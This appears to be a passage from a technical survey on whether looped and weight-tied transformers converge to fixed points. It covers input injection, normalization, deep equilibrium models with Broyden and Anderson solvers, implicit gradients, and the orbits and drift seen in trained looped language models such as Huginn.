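Convergence is not, as one can see from a single number with the update

$$h \mapsto 0.5h - 2\tanh(h).$$

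A looped update can keep its state bounded without having a stable fixed point. One example is $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t - 2\tanh(x_t)$. Each step halves the old state and adds a term that never exceeds 2 in size, so the state ends up within 4 of zero. The only fixed point is 0, and it is unstable because the slope there is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$, which is greater than 1 in size. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.149, 0.222 and −0.326, and ends up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03.

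Buehlmaier observed similar behavior in transformer blocks with random weights. With vectors of length 32, one of ten blocks with a carry of 0.3 and two of ten with a carry of 0.9 had not settled after 20,000 loops. In those cases, the state stayed bounded but kept moving. Buehlmaier then tried 100 random blocks at each of several vector lengths, with a carry of 0.9. The share that did not settle was 17% at length 32 and 29% at length 256. All of these blocks satisfied Parcae's constraint, though a finite run can't prove that a loop will never settle, and trained blocks may behave differently.

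A carry below 1 isn't necessary for convergence either. The least-squares loop adds an update, $-\eta(Az - b)$, to the old state, so its carry counts as 1. It converges because the update pulls the state back. If we left the update out of the analysis, we would classify the loop as only marginally stable. A spectral radius below 1, which Blayney and colleagues call a necessary condition for convergence, is necessary for the linear loop but not for the full one.

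The constraint does rule out unlimited growth of the state, which can be hard to notice. When Buehlmaier trained a tiny model without the constraint, its carry reached 1.84 and the norm of its state reached 9,570 at the highest learning rate. The loss stayed finite because the model normalizes the state before reading out its answer.

### Why the input has to enter at every loop

If the least-squares loop receives $b$ only as its starting state, the update becomes $z \mapsto z - \eta Az$, and the iterates approach $(0, 0)$ for every $b$. For $b = (1, 1)$, they are $(1, 1)$, $(0, 0.9)$, $(0, 0.81)$ and so on. The first entry of $b$ disappears after one loop, and less than 1% of the second remains after 44 loops.

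A loop could avoid this by keeping a copy of $b$ in spare entries of the state and reading it at each pass. Perfect copying requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1, because the copy decays if the eigenvalue is smaller.

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that training will essentially never produce an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Without injection, the fixed points are the solutions of $f(x) - x = 0$, which has as many equations as unknowns. Such systems usually have isolated solutions, just as two curves in a plane usually cross at separate points. A continuous line of solutions would require an eigenvalue of 1, and Labovich proves that almost no choice of weights gives that eigenvalue. The proof assumes that, at a fixed point, small changes to the weights and the state can together move $f(x) - x$ in every direction.

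A loop without injection therefore has a countable set of isolated fixed points, and only finitely many if the state stays in a closed, bounded region. Through the starting state, the input can determine which fixed point the loop reaches, but it cannot change where the fixed points are.

Learning to make this selection is also difficult. If the loop converges to an attracting fixed point, the derivative of the final state with respect to the starting state shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, so the gradient provides almost no information about how to improve the selection.

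How restrictive this is depends on the task. The number of fixed points can be finite but very large, and a sudoku's solution is one of finitely many grids, so selecting among isolated points could in principle be enough to solve it. The argument also concerns a loop that runs until it converges, whereas Ouro runs its loop four times. Labovich checks the assumption for linear loops and acknowledges that this does not establish it for transformers.

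Injection removes the restriction because each input defines its own map. If the Jacobian $J$ at the fixed point has spectral radius below 1, the fixed point moves smoothly with the input:

$$\frac{\partial s^\star}{\partial e} = (I - J)^{-1}\frac{\partial R}{\partial e}.$$

In the least-squares loop, $J = I - \eta A$ and the derivative of the update with respect to $b$ is $\eta I$, so the formula gives $A^{-1}$. Raising the second entry of $b$ by 1 moves the fixed point by 10. The loop settles slowly in the same direction in which the fixed point depends most on the input, but the effect of a small change in the starting state dies out.

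Labovich tested these ideas with one-layer looped transformers on sudoku, chess puzzles and prefix sums (finding whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even). The models used up to 30 loops in training and 500 in testing, where the problems were harder. The table gives the percentage of fully correct answers for the best settings of each design, averaged over ten training runs. "Outer normalization" means normalizing the output of a pass, including its residual connection.

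| Hard test problems | Looped, no injection | Injection only | Injection and outer normalization | Ordinary 15-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 8.5 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 17.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 40.5 |
| Prefix sums | 0.0 | 95.6 | 99.9 | not compared |

The prefix-sum result fits the theory well. Training used 32-bit strings and testing used 512-bit strings, which changes the size of the state. A model that has learned to select among fixed points at one size won't necessarily find suitable ones at another. Sudoku grids and chessboards stay the same size, and the models without injection solved some of the hard problems on them.

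### How normalization helps a loop settle

A normalizer such as LayerNorm ignores the scale of its input. It gives essentially the same output for $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(10, 20, 30)$, so a change of fixed size affects the output ten times less when the input is the larger vector. Tomihari and Karakida (2025) prove a corresponding bound for attention loops in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*. The longer the vectors entering the normalizer, the less a single pass can amplify a disturbance.

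Labovich argues that outer normalization helps by shrinking the Jacobian of the whole loop. In the sudoku models that settled, removing the normalizers' contribution from the calculation raised the spectral radius from below 1 to roughly 4 or more.

Without outer normalization, stability depends more on where the input enters. Suppose a single layer's update has slope $a$ and the injection step multiplies the state by $w$. Most looped models inject the input into the residual stream, so each loop multiplies a disturbance by $(1 + a)w$. Labovich also tried feeding the input only to the attention and MLP parts, leaving the old state on the residual path, which changes the factor to $1 + aw$. When $a$ is near 0 and $w = 0.5$, the usual design roughly halves a disturbance on each loop, while the alternative leaves it almost unchanged. The alternative settles only if the layer's update opposes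 the disturbance.

None of the sudoku models that used this alternative injection scheme without outer normalization settled on any of the five puzzles Labovich checked. With outer normalization, the same scheme gave the best sudoku accuracy.

But that best design settled on only two of the five puzzles, whereas a less accurate one without outer normalization settled on all five. Five puzzles are too few to establish a pattern, but outer normalization may help for reasons other than convergence. Labovich treats stable, input-dependent fixed points as necessary but not sufficient for reliable extrapolation. The conditions are also local, so meeting them doesn't guarantee that the loop will reach the fixed point from its actual starting state.

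### False convergence in untrained models

Blayney and colleagues ran randomly initialized 12-layer models to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. They used the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection, and averaged over five random seeds. Most schemes led to a stable fixed point with injection, and none did without it. Ouro's scheme was unstable even with injection, which the researchers report as a curiosity. Ouro normalizes its state after every loop, so normalization does not guarantee convergence, even combined with injection.

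Part of the benefit of injection comes from the matrix that combines the state with the input. Blayney and colleagues prove that, for models that don't normalize the residual stream, the usual random initialization gives a carry with spectral radius below 1 when the vectors have many dimensions. With Xavier initialization, a common choice, the radius is about 0.82. Without injection, the residual connection passes on the whole old state, so the radius is 1.

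One of the unstable designs normalizes only the inputs to attention and the MLP, and has no injection. The norm of its state grew without limit, so each new update became small relative to the state and hardly changed its direction. The model appeared to converge because the cosine similarity between the state and its final value, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths, became very high.

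For example, suppose the state after $k$ loops is $(1, k)$. It moves by exactly 1 at every loop, yet the cosine similarity between the states after loops 100 and 101 is only about five billionths below 1. The relative step size is misleading too, since it falls to about 1% at loop 100 and 0.1% at loop 1,000. Measuring the absolute step, or plotting the norm next to the cosine similarity, shows that the state is still moving.

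The model's output might still stop changing, because the final normalization also discards the state's length. But the state has not reached a fixed point, so it would be incorrect to linearize as if it had.

### Loops with an energy that always falls

A loop can be certain to settle without being a contraction. Each pass of the least-squares loop with $\eta = 1$ lowers the quantity

$$E(z) = \tfrac12 z^\top Az - b^\top z,$$

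which runs 0, −1.45, −2.22 and so on when the loop starts from zero, and approaches −5.5. Researchers call such a function an energy. If every pass lowers it except at a fixed point, the state can never return to where it has been, which rules out cycles. More exactly, if the map and the energy are continuous and the state stays bounded, the state approaches the set of fixed points. If those points are isolated, it converges to one of them, though there may be several to choose from.

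Attention has an energy under special conditions. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$, and let a matrix $W$ determine how strongly tokens attend to each other. Consider

$$E = -\sum_{i,j}\exp(\beta\, x_i^\top W x_j),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. This energy is low when tokens match each other strongly. If $W$ is symmetric, the direction in which $x_i$ should move to lower $E$ fastest is a positive multiple of

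$$\sum_j \exp(\beta\, x_i^\top W x_j)\,W x_j.$$

Attention computes the same sum if it also uses $W$ as its value matrix, the matrix that transforms the vectors before they are averaged. It then divides the sum by a positive number so that the weights add up to 1, but this changes only how fast the tokens move. Tokens that move in the direction of attention's output in infinitesimally small steps therefore move downhill.

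Standard attention doesn't meet these conditions. Tomihari and Karakida list three that the energy argument usually requires: symmetric weights, a single attention head and continuous time. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) notes that learned weights need not be symmetric and leaves the general case to future research. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives a weight-tied transformer with both attention and a feedforward layer from an energy. However, the design requires a single matrix for queries, keys and values, and symmetric feedforward weights.

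Symmetry matters because it makes the influence between tokens mutual. Without it, one token can move toward another that moves away from it, and the two can cycle back to an earlier state, which is impossible if the energy always falls. Continuous time also matters, because a long discrete step can overshoot and raise the energy. In the least-squares loop with $\eta = 2.5$, the first entry jumps from 0 past its target of 1 to 2.5, and its share of the energy rises from 0 to 0.625.

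Tomihari and Karakida partly relax the first two conditions. The matrix that sets the attention weights may be asymmetric if the asymmetry has no effect on combinations of the initial token vectors. The model may have several heads if they work in separate low-dimensional subspaces. The value matrices must still be symmetric, and time must still be continuous.

Tomihari and Karakida also cite experiments in which attention loops oscillate. A loop that returns to an earlier state cannot have an energy that falls at every pass, so no choice of energy will work for attention in general. Giving up the guarantee may even be worthwhile. One model they discuss, a looped network of artificial oscillators, has an energy under certain conditions, but its designers dropped those conditions to improve performance.

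### Designing a loop to converge

Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, derived design advice from this theory. Pethick starts from a model that adds the embedded input $u$ to its state, $x_{k+1} = S(u + x_k)$. Setting $z = (u + x)/2$ and $T(z) = S(2z)$ turns this into

$$z_{k+1} = \beta u + (1 - \beta)T(z_k), \qquad \beta = \tfrac12.$$

This is Halpern iteration, a 1967 method for finding fixed points of $T$ while pulling the state back toward an anchor $u$. If $T$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, the loop is a contraction whenever $(1 - \beta)L < 1$, which for $\beta = \tfrac12$ means $L < 2$.

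Pethick concludes that injection can make the loop converge even if $T$ is mildly expansive. But the condition $L < 2$ for $T$ is equivalent to requiring the original block $S$ to be a contraction, because $T(z) = S(2z)$ has twice the Lipschitz constant of $S$.

The constant pull toward $u$ also prevents the loop from reaching a fixed point of $T$, unless $u$ is already one. Suppose $T$ clips numbers to the interval $[0, 1]$. For $u = 3$, the closest fixed point of $T$ is 1, but with $\beta = \tfrac12$ the loop settles at 2, since $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2$.

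Pethick addresses this by slowly reducing the anchor weight, using $\beta_k = 1/\log(k + 3)$. If $T$ has fixed points and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the loop then converges to the fixed point of $T$ closest to $u$, so different inputs can reach different fixed points of the same map. The schedule is slow so that training can compute gradients through only the last loops with little error. In the example, a state that starts at 3 is still at about 1.56 after 33 loops and 1.29 after 1,000. The full update also changes from loop to loop, so the model no longer iterates a single map.

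The remaining advice is to keep the Lipschitz constant small, which ordinary residual connections make harder. If attention and the MLP have Lipschitz constants $L_A$ and $L_M$, a block that adds their outputs to the state can have a constant as large as $(1 + L_A)(1 + L_M)$. Pethick replaces each addition with a weighted average of the old state and the new output.

Limits on the weights then control $L_A$ and $L_M$. For attention and simple MLPs, limiting the spectral norm of each matrix is enough, although the attention result uses a variant in which the attention weights each token receives also add up to 1. SwiGLU, an MLP used in many recent language models, multiplies two transformed copies of its input. Its slope grows with the size of the input, so the input must be normalized first, and two of its matrices need limits on the length of their rows as well as on their spectral norms.

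Normalization can be very steep for small vectors. The Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm, a common normalizer, is its gain divided by $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a gain of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the Lipschitz constant is 1,000. Pethick makes $\epsilon$ large enough to keep it at or below 1.

None of these limits is necessary for a fixed point merely to exist. Pethick shows that a continuous loop with any Lipschitz constant has a fixed point if all the information from the old state passes through a normalizer. A residual path that bypasses the normalizer removes this guarantee, because the loop can then keep adding to its state, as $h \mapsto h + 2$ does.

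The advice on weights has some experimental support. Pethick built an optimizer around the limits, and it trained a small language model faster than the widely used Muon optimizer, with and without looping. None of the experiments Pethick lists among the paper's contributions tests the slowly vanishing anchor.

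## Models trained to reach a fixed point

Normalization and input injection can help a loop settle, but a model's output still depends on how many loops it runs. Deep equilibrium models (DEQs) remove this dependence by using the fixed point itself as their output.

### Do weight-tied networks settle?

Bai and colleagues based DEQs partly on tests of two trained weight-tied networks, a convolutional network and a universal transformer. When they ran these for unusually many passes on texts of 100 to 800 tokens, both tended to converge. But the transformer's state usually ended up oscillating around a fixed point, and a root-finding algorithm found that point much more easily than further passes did.

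ALBERT is a version of the text encoder BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. *ALBERT* (2019) cites DEQs but reports that the model's embeddings "are oscillating rather than converging".

The two reports are compatible. A state can oscillate around a fixed point without reaching it, so ALBERT may have a fixed point even though it oscillates. ALBERT also receives its input only at the start, whereas DEQs receive it at every evaluation of the block.

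### Finding the point with a solver

A DEQ's output is the state $z^\star$ that satisfies $z^\star = f(z^\star, x)$, where $f$ is the block and $x$ the input. Equivalently, $z^\star$ is a root of

$$g(z) = f(z, x) - z.$$

Newton's method would find the root by using the inverse of $g$'s Jacobian at each step, but that matrix is far too large. Bai and colleagues instead use Broyden's method, which keeps an approximation $B$ to the inverse and improves it after each step by checking how much $g$ actually changed:

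$$z_{k+1} = z_k - B_k\,g(z_k).$$

The initial choice $B_0 = -I$ makes the first step $z_0 + g(z_0) = f(z_0, x)$, which is an ordinary pass through the block. Later steps generally differ from ordinary passes.

For a single number, Broyden's method draws a straight line through the last two values of $g$ and moves to where the line crosses zero. The map $h \mapsto 2h - 4$ has a fixed point at 4 that repels nearby values. Starting from 0, plain iteration gives 0, −4, −12, −28 and so on. Broyden's method also moves from 0 to −4, but the line through $g(0) = -4$ and $g(-4) = -8$ crosses zero at 4, so its next step reaches the fixed point.

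Anderson's method, a common alternative, combines several recent states. It computes weights that add up to 1 and bring the weighted sum of the $g$ values as close to zero as possible, then applies the same weights to the block's outputs to get the next state. In the example, the first state gets a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1. The weighted $g$ values cancel, and the next state is $2 \times (-4) - (-12) = 4$.

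Both methods are exact here because the map is linear. With a real network, they need more steps and can fail.

### Training through the solution

Training needs to know how the output changes when a parameter $\theta$ of the block changes. Differentiating both sides of $z^\star = f(z^\star, x)$ gives

$$\frac{dz^\star}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} + J\frac{dz^\star}{d\theta},$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ with respect to the state, taken at $z^\star$. Collecting the terms brings in $(I - J)^{-1}$, the same factor that determines how a fixed point moves with its input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ is

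$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z^\star}(I - J)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}.$$

Implicit differentiation computes gradients from only the final state, so the memory needed to train a deep equilibrium model (DEQ) stays constant however many steps the solver takes. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every layer, so its memory use grows with depth.

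The model doesn't compute the inverse directly. It solves

$$u = J^\top u + \left(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z^\star}\right)^{\!\top}$$

for $u$, which is another fixed-point problem, this time a linear one.

The map $h \mapsto ah + b$ shows what the inverse does. Its fixed point is $b/(1-a)$, so raising $b$ by 1 moves the fixed point by $1/(1-a)$. For $a = 0.5$ this is 2, which is also the sum $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots$ of the effects of raising $b$ in the last loop, the one before it, and so on. For $a = 2$ the sum diverges, but the fixed point is $-b$ and its derivative is $-1$, which matches the formula. The inverse therefore gives the correct gradient even at a fixed point that iteration moves away from.

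Bai and colleagues tested DEQs on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. A medium-sized DEQ reached a perplexity of 24.2 and needed 2.7 GB of memory in training, while a 16-layer Transformer-XL of similar size reached 24.3 and needed 8.5 GB. A smaller DEQ reached 32.4, compared with 34.9 for a weight-tied 16-layer Transformer-XL with about as many parameters. However, DEQs took about 2.8 times as long to train as an 18-layer transformer and 1.8 times as long to run.

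### Growing instability and a penalty on the Jacobian

In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) report that the solvers in all earlier DEQs needed more steps as training went on, with some needing over three times as many by the end. They suggest that the models were learning to act like deeper networks.

Developers usually capped the number of steps. But the gradient formula holds only at a fixed point, so stopping too early makes the training gradient noisy.

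DEQs were also sensitive to small design changes. A transformer DEQ without layer normalization at the end of its block diverged after about 25,000 training steps, and one without weight normalization failed after around 18,000. Weight decay, which keeps weights small in ordinary networks, often made the instability worse.

The 2021 paper links these problems to growth in the Jacobian at the fixed point. It adds a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is never smaller than the spectral radius, so a value below 1 would guarantee that plain iteration converges from nearby states. This condition is much stricter than necessary. For example, in 10,000 dimensions, 0.1 times the identity matrix has a spectral radius of 0.1 but a Frobenius norm of 10. The penalty can therefore help even when the norm is well above 1.

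The penalty also makes the backward pass easier, because the same Jacobian appears in the equation for $u$. Regularized DEQs were generally two to three times faster than earlier ones, and in image classification they were nearly as fast as conventional networks such as ResNet-101.

### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, changed where the solver starts. Their Attractor Models first run an ordinary transformer, the backbone, which proposes an output embedding $y_0$. A smaller module then refines the proposal by solving

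$$y^\star = T(y^\star + y_0)$$

with Anderson's method. The solver stops when the remaining error is small relative to the state, or when it reaches a step limit. The proposal $y_0$ serves as the injected input.

In tests with 60-million-parameter models, starting from the proposal gave a perplexity of 34.05, and 99.7% of tokens converged. Starting from zero gave a perplexity of 43.87, and 71.3% of tokens converged. When the model started from the proposal but did not inject it again, the perplexity was 51.92 and 12.4% of tokens converged.

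Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also simplified the gradient by replacing $(I - J)^{-1}$ with $I$, the first term of the series $I + J + J^2 + \dots$. The full calculation improved perplexity by only 0.14 over this one-step gradient and used 4.8 times the memory. For puzzles, which had little training data, they found the one-step gradient too crude and used a more accurate approximation. HRM also uses a one-step gradient.

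At 770 million parameters, an Attractor Model reached a validation perplexity of 12.09, compared with 12.49 for Parcae and 13.08 for an ordinary transformer. Across the three sizes tested, Attractor Models also needed 25–31% less training compute than Parcae. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad say that the 770-million-parameter model outperforms a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer trained on twice as much text. It had a better perplexity on LAMBADA (15.21 against 17.26) and a better average on the CORE benchmarks (26.8 against 25.5), but the larger transformer had a slightly better validation perplexity (11.95 against 12.09).

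The trained models performed best after one solver step, and reading the answer straight from the backbone's proposal worked almost as well. At 140 million parameters, the proposal alone matched or beat Parcae with eight loops. Training the fixed point also trains the backbone, so its proposals move closer to the state the solver would have found. The paper calls this equilibrium internalization.

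An ordinary stack of layers produces nearly the final answer before the solver starts, so an analysis of only the refinement module's fixed point would miss most of the computation.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad argue that implicit gradients also discourage unstable fixed points, because $I - J$ becomes hard to invert near the edge of stability. That holds when an eigenvalue of $J$ approaches 1, but not when one approaches −1, the case that produces oscillation, because the corresponding eigenvalue of $I - J$ then approaches 2. They also train their language models with the one-step gradient, which omits the inverse.

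### Stopping at convergence

A looped model can also stop when its state converges, instead of learning a rule for when to stop. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) introduces FPRM, a looped transformer for puzzles, which runs until a pass barely changes its state. The change is measured as the largest change in any entry relative to the largest entry of the new state. In the paper's tests of adaptive computation, the threshold was 0.1, so the final state is only roughly a fixed point.

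Between loops, FPRM multiplies the old state by learned factors and adds the input. If these factors are small enough, the loop is a contraction. Training doesn't enforce this, and on some inputs the state kept oscillating in a small region. FPRM therefore moves only part of the way toward the block's output:

$$z \mapsto \eta f(z, x) + (1 - \eta)z, \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1.$$

This damping doesn't move the fixed points, because the damped update returns $z$ exactly when $f(z, x) = z$. But it changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Jacobian to $1 - \eta + \eta\lambda$. If every $\lambda$ has a real part below 1, a small enough $\eta$ makes the fixed point attracting.

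Plain iteration of $h \mapsto 0.5h - 2\tanh(h)$ keeps alternating around the fixed point 0 without converging, because the slope there is −1.5. Damping with $\eta = 0.5$ changes the slope to −0.25, so the iteration converges. A state that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.025, 0.006 and then −0.0015. Damping doesn't make the iteration converge for $h \mapsto 2h - 4$, because the slope becomes $1 + \eta$, which is still above 1. Broyden's method finds that map's fixed point in two steps.

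FPRM lowers $\eta$ whenever the remaining error has not improved for several loops. During training, it also stops if $\eta$ becomes very small, so stopping doesn't always mean that the state has converged.

With 7 million parameters, FPRM solved 94.2% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard sudokus. TRM, which is the same size, had a reported score of 74.7%. In another test, the models tracked the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, with 32 shuffles in training and 128 in testing. FPRM ran more loops on longer series and reached 98.1% accuracy. TRM with learned halting reached 65.3%, even with an extra layer suited to the task.

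FPRM also differs from TRM in its normalization and residual connections, so these scores don't isolate the effect of stopping at convergence. Movahedi and colleagues did not test FPRM on natural language. When they tried to reproduce the 91.4% that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report for an Attractor Model on Sudoku-Extreme, they got 71.4%.

### Training through only the last loops

Most looped language models run the loop and backpropagate through it instead of using a solver. To save memory, they often backpropagate through only the last few passes. Huginn, for example, uses the last eight. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that this shortcut also changes what the loop learns.

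The models have about 100 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and use input injection. They were tested with far more loops than in training. The table gives their perplexity on WikiText-103.

| Loops in training | Backpropagation | 5 loops | 64 loops | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | all 5 loops | 20.62 | 26.09 | +26.5% |
| Always 5 | last 2 loops | 22.29 | 22.71 | +1.9% |
| Random, mean 5 | all loops | 21.15 | 20.94 | −1.0% |

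These models started from random states. Starting from zero gave similar results, with increases of 25.5% for full backpropagation and 1.1% for truncated.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how many loops the gradient passes through. When it passes through all five, training can shape the early loops to prepare for the later ones. The result can work like a five-step program, and nothing in training pushes it to give a good answer after a sixth step. When the gradient passes through only two loops, training can't shape the earlier ones in this way. It instead teaches the block to turn whatever state it receives into a good prediction, which favors states that further loops leave unchanged.

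Truncating backpropagation made perplexity at five loops 8% higher than with full backpropagation, and it wasn't necessary for stability. When models were trained with a random number of loops, full backpropagation worked well at both depths, presumably because the model could not rely on any particular loop being the last. In models of 400 million parameters, also trained with random numbers of loops, backpropagating through at least the last four loops gave perplexities within 1% of full backpropagation.

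Input injection was essential. Without it, the fully trained model's perplexity rose from 40 at five loops to over 9,000 at 64, and the truncated model's was already above 1,000 at five loops.

The model in the table's first row can still have fixed points, despite the large increase shown there. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues ran models for up to 1,024 loops and applied a strict convergence check to 304 passages of text. A model trained with exactly five loops passed on 206 passages, and one trained with random loop counts passed on 191. Both kinds of model often settle, but the fixed-depth model's predictions get worse along the way, so a fixed point can attract the state and still give poor predictions.

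Training failed from the start at all five learning rates tried when the gradient was computed only at the final state, as if that state were already a fixed point. This method assumes a stable fixed point, and none existed early in training. Attractor Models train successfully with an even shorter approximation, perhaps because the backbone gives their solver a good starting state.

### Should language models learn fixed points?

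Ouro and some other looped models use a small, fixed number of loops and aren't trained to converge. Each loop adds computation during training and text generation, which is a practical reason to use few of them. Fixing the number also lets training concentrate on the one depth that users will run, and lets each loop compute something different.

Huang and colleagues favor fixed points, but their experiments support part of this case. At 1.6 billion parameters and five loops, their fixed-depth model had a WikiText-103 perplexity of 8.99 and solved 50.6% of GSM8K problems. A model trained with Huginn's distribution of random loop counts had a perplexity of 9.23 and solved 44.1%.

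Supporters of fixed points want to choose how much computation a model uses after it has been trained, and to use more on hard inputs. This is safe only if extra loops don't make the answer worse. Near a fixed point, the last state can also replace the earlier ones, which saves memory in training and lets loops share cached attention data when generating text.

The loss in accuracy may be avoidable. Huang and colleagues let the model learn how often to train at each depth. A penalty kept the average depth near five, and another term kept the depths varied. At 1.6 billion parameters, the model reached a perplexity of 9.11 and scored 50.3% on GSM8K, close to the fixed-depth results. They trained each configuration only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

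A very strong contraction limits what a loop can express, but settling to a fixed point need not. For example, Bai and colleagues construct a weight-tied network that imitates an ordinary network with $L$ layers. Its state has one slot for each layer. Each pass computes the first slot from the injected input, and each later slot by applying its layer to the contents of the slot before it. After $L$ passes, the state is a fixed point in which every slot holds the correct output of its layer.

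There is a fairly strong case for using a fixed depth if a model will always run four or five loops. Training it to reach a fixed point is easier to justify when the number of loops has to vary. The choice is less clear given the results for Attractor Models, whose predictions improved with training toward a fixed point even though they hardly use the loop after training.

### What a solver's steps mean

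A DEQ's equation specifies its final state but not the steps for reaching it. With the same weights, Broyden's and Anderson's methods can pass through different intermediate states, and changing a solver's settings can also change those states. Anderson's method can combine earlier outputs with negative coefficients, as in the one-number example, to produce a state that the block never output. A researcher who decoded the third solver step and treated it as the model's third step of reasoning would be interpreting the numerical method as much as the model.

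Huginn's intermediate states don't have this problem, because each is the block's actual output and the next loop's input. They are part of the computation the model learned, though they may still be hard to interpret.

A DEQ's solver can return a fixed point where the Jacobian $J$ has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, as Bai and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper. An ordinary loop is unlikely to end at such a point. One can test for this by adding a little noise to $z^\star$ and running the ordinary loop. If the state moves away from $z^\star$, the eigenvalues of $J$ don't describe how the model reached its answer, but $J$ still determines how the answer responds to the input, through $(I - J)^{-1}$.

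Each step of FPRM's damped loop moves the state a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the block's output, so the stability of a fixed point depends on the eigenvalues $1 - \eta + \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue of the block's undamped Jacobian. An analyst who used $\lambda$ alone could wrongly predict that the state spirals away from a fixed point that it actually converges to. Because FPRM can lower $\eta$ during a run, the same fixed point may repel the state in early loops and attract it in later ones.

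## Convergence, orbits and drift in trained language models

Huginn, retrofitted Llama, Parcae and Ouro were trained to predict text. Their training doesn't directly reward reaching a fixed point, so researchers have to measure whether their states settle. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops, four times the average used in training, and found that the states of many tokens settle, while others orbit or keep drifting in one direction.

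### Telling the behaviors apart

Researchers usually measure the distance from each state to a late one, such as the state after 128 loops, which stands in for the fixed point. This distance is always zero at loop 128, so convergence has to be judged from how the distance changes before then. For $h \mapsto 0.5h + 2$, starting from 0, the distance halves at every loop (4, 2, 1, 0.5) and is negligible long before loop 128. For $h \mapsto h + 2$, it falls by 2 at every loop and reaches zero only at loop 128. For $h \mapsto 8 - h$, starting from 3, the state alternates between 3 and 5, so the distance alternates between 0 and 2.

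| Behavior across loops | Length of each step | Distance to the state after loop 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Settling at a fixed point | shrinks quickly toward zero | falls early, then stays near zero |
| Slowly decaying spiral | shrinks slowly | rises and falls, with shrinking swings |
| Lasting orbit | does not shrink to zero | rises and falls, returning near zero on each turn |
| Drift | stays similar, or shrinks too slowly for the state to settle | keeps falling until the last loop |

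Step length alone is not a reliable test of convergence, because a state can keep drifting while its steps shrink toward zero. For example, a state that takes steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in one direction travels 5.2 units in 100 loops and 9.8 in 10,000, and it never settles.

We also can't tell a slow spiral from a lasting orbit in a short run. A spiral that shrinks by 1% per loop is still 28% of its original size after 128 loops, and one that shrinks by 0.1% is still 88%. When a paper reports an orbit, we can safely conclude only that the state was still circling when the run ended.

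### Cycles across layers

A different kind of cycle appears when one plots the state after every layer instead of once per loop. Suppose a block has two layers, $h \mapsto 0.5h + 4$ followed by $h \mapsto h - 1$. A full pass computes $0.5h + 3$, which has the fixed point 6. Starting from 6, the first layer outputs 7 and the second outputs 6. A plot of every layer's output looks like an oscillation between 6 and 7, although the state is 6 at the end of every loop.

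This is a cyclic fixed point. Blayney and colleagues prove that a converged block always has one. Let the block apply layers $B_1, \dots, B_k$ in order, and let $X'$ be its fixed point:

$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(X'))\cdots) = X'.$$

Applying $B_1$ to both sides and writing $Y = B_1(X')$ gives

$$B_1(B_k(\cdots B_2(Y)\cdots)) = Y.$$

So $Y$ is a fixed point of the same loop entered at the second layer, and repeating the step gives a fixed point of the loop entered at each remaining layer. In the example, the loop entered at the second layer computes $0.5(h - 1) + 4 = 0.5h + 3.5$, which has the fixed point 7. The argument also works with input injection.

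Attention has to settle as well. A layer's attention weights come from scores of the form $XMX^\top/\sqrt d$, where $X$ is the array entering the attention part, $M$ combines the learned query and key matrices, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If $X$ changes by $\Delta$ between two loops and its norm never exceeds $B$, the scores change by at most $2B\lVert M\rVert\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt d$. The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, at most halves that change:

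$$\lVert\text{change in weights}\rVert \le \frac{B\lVert M\rVert}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert.$$

Normalization guarantees that some limit $B$ exists, but the bound can be loose. For 100 tokens with normalized vectors of 2,048 entries each, $B$ is about 450. With $d = 64$, the factor multiplying $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is then about $57\lVert M\rVert$, so the bound guarantees nearly constant attention only once the state has almost stopped changing.

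In practice, attention patterns stabilize before the state does. Blayney and colleagues compared the attention patterns of all layers over eight loops and found that each layer's pattern most resembled its own pattern in other loops. This was true even of Ouro, whose state does not settle. Over longer runs, Ouro's patterns moved away from those it had in training. The proof shows only that attention settles if the state does, so a few loops of stable attention are not evidence of a fixed point.

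### Huginn's orbits and sliders

Geiping and colleagues plotted the distance from each token's state to its state after 128 loops, using a prompt containing an unsafe question. Tokens settled at very different speeds. The slowest included the key words of the question, "really wrong", and the beginning of the model's response. Three identical dots in the text behaved differently, so the speed depends on context as well as on the token. The distance for the token "school" repeatedly rose and fell.

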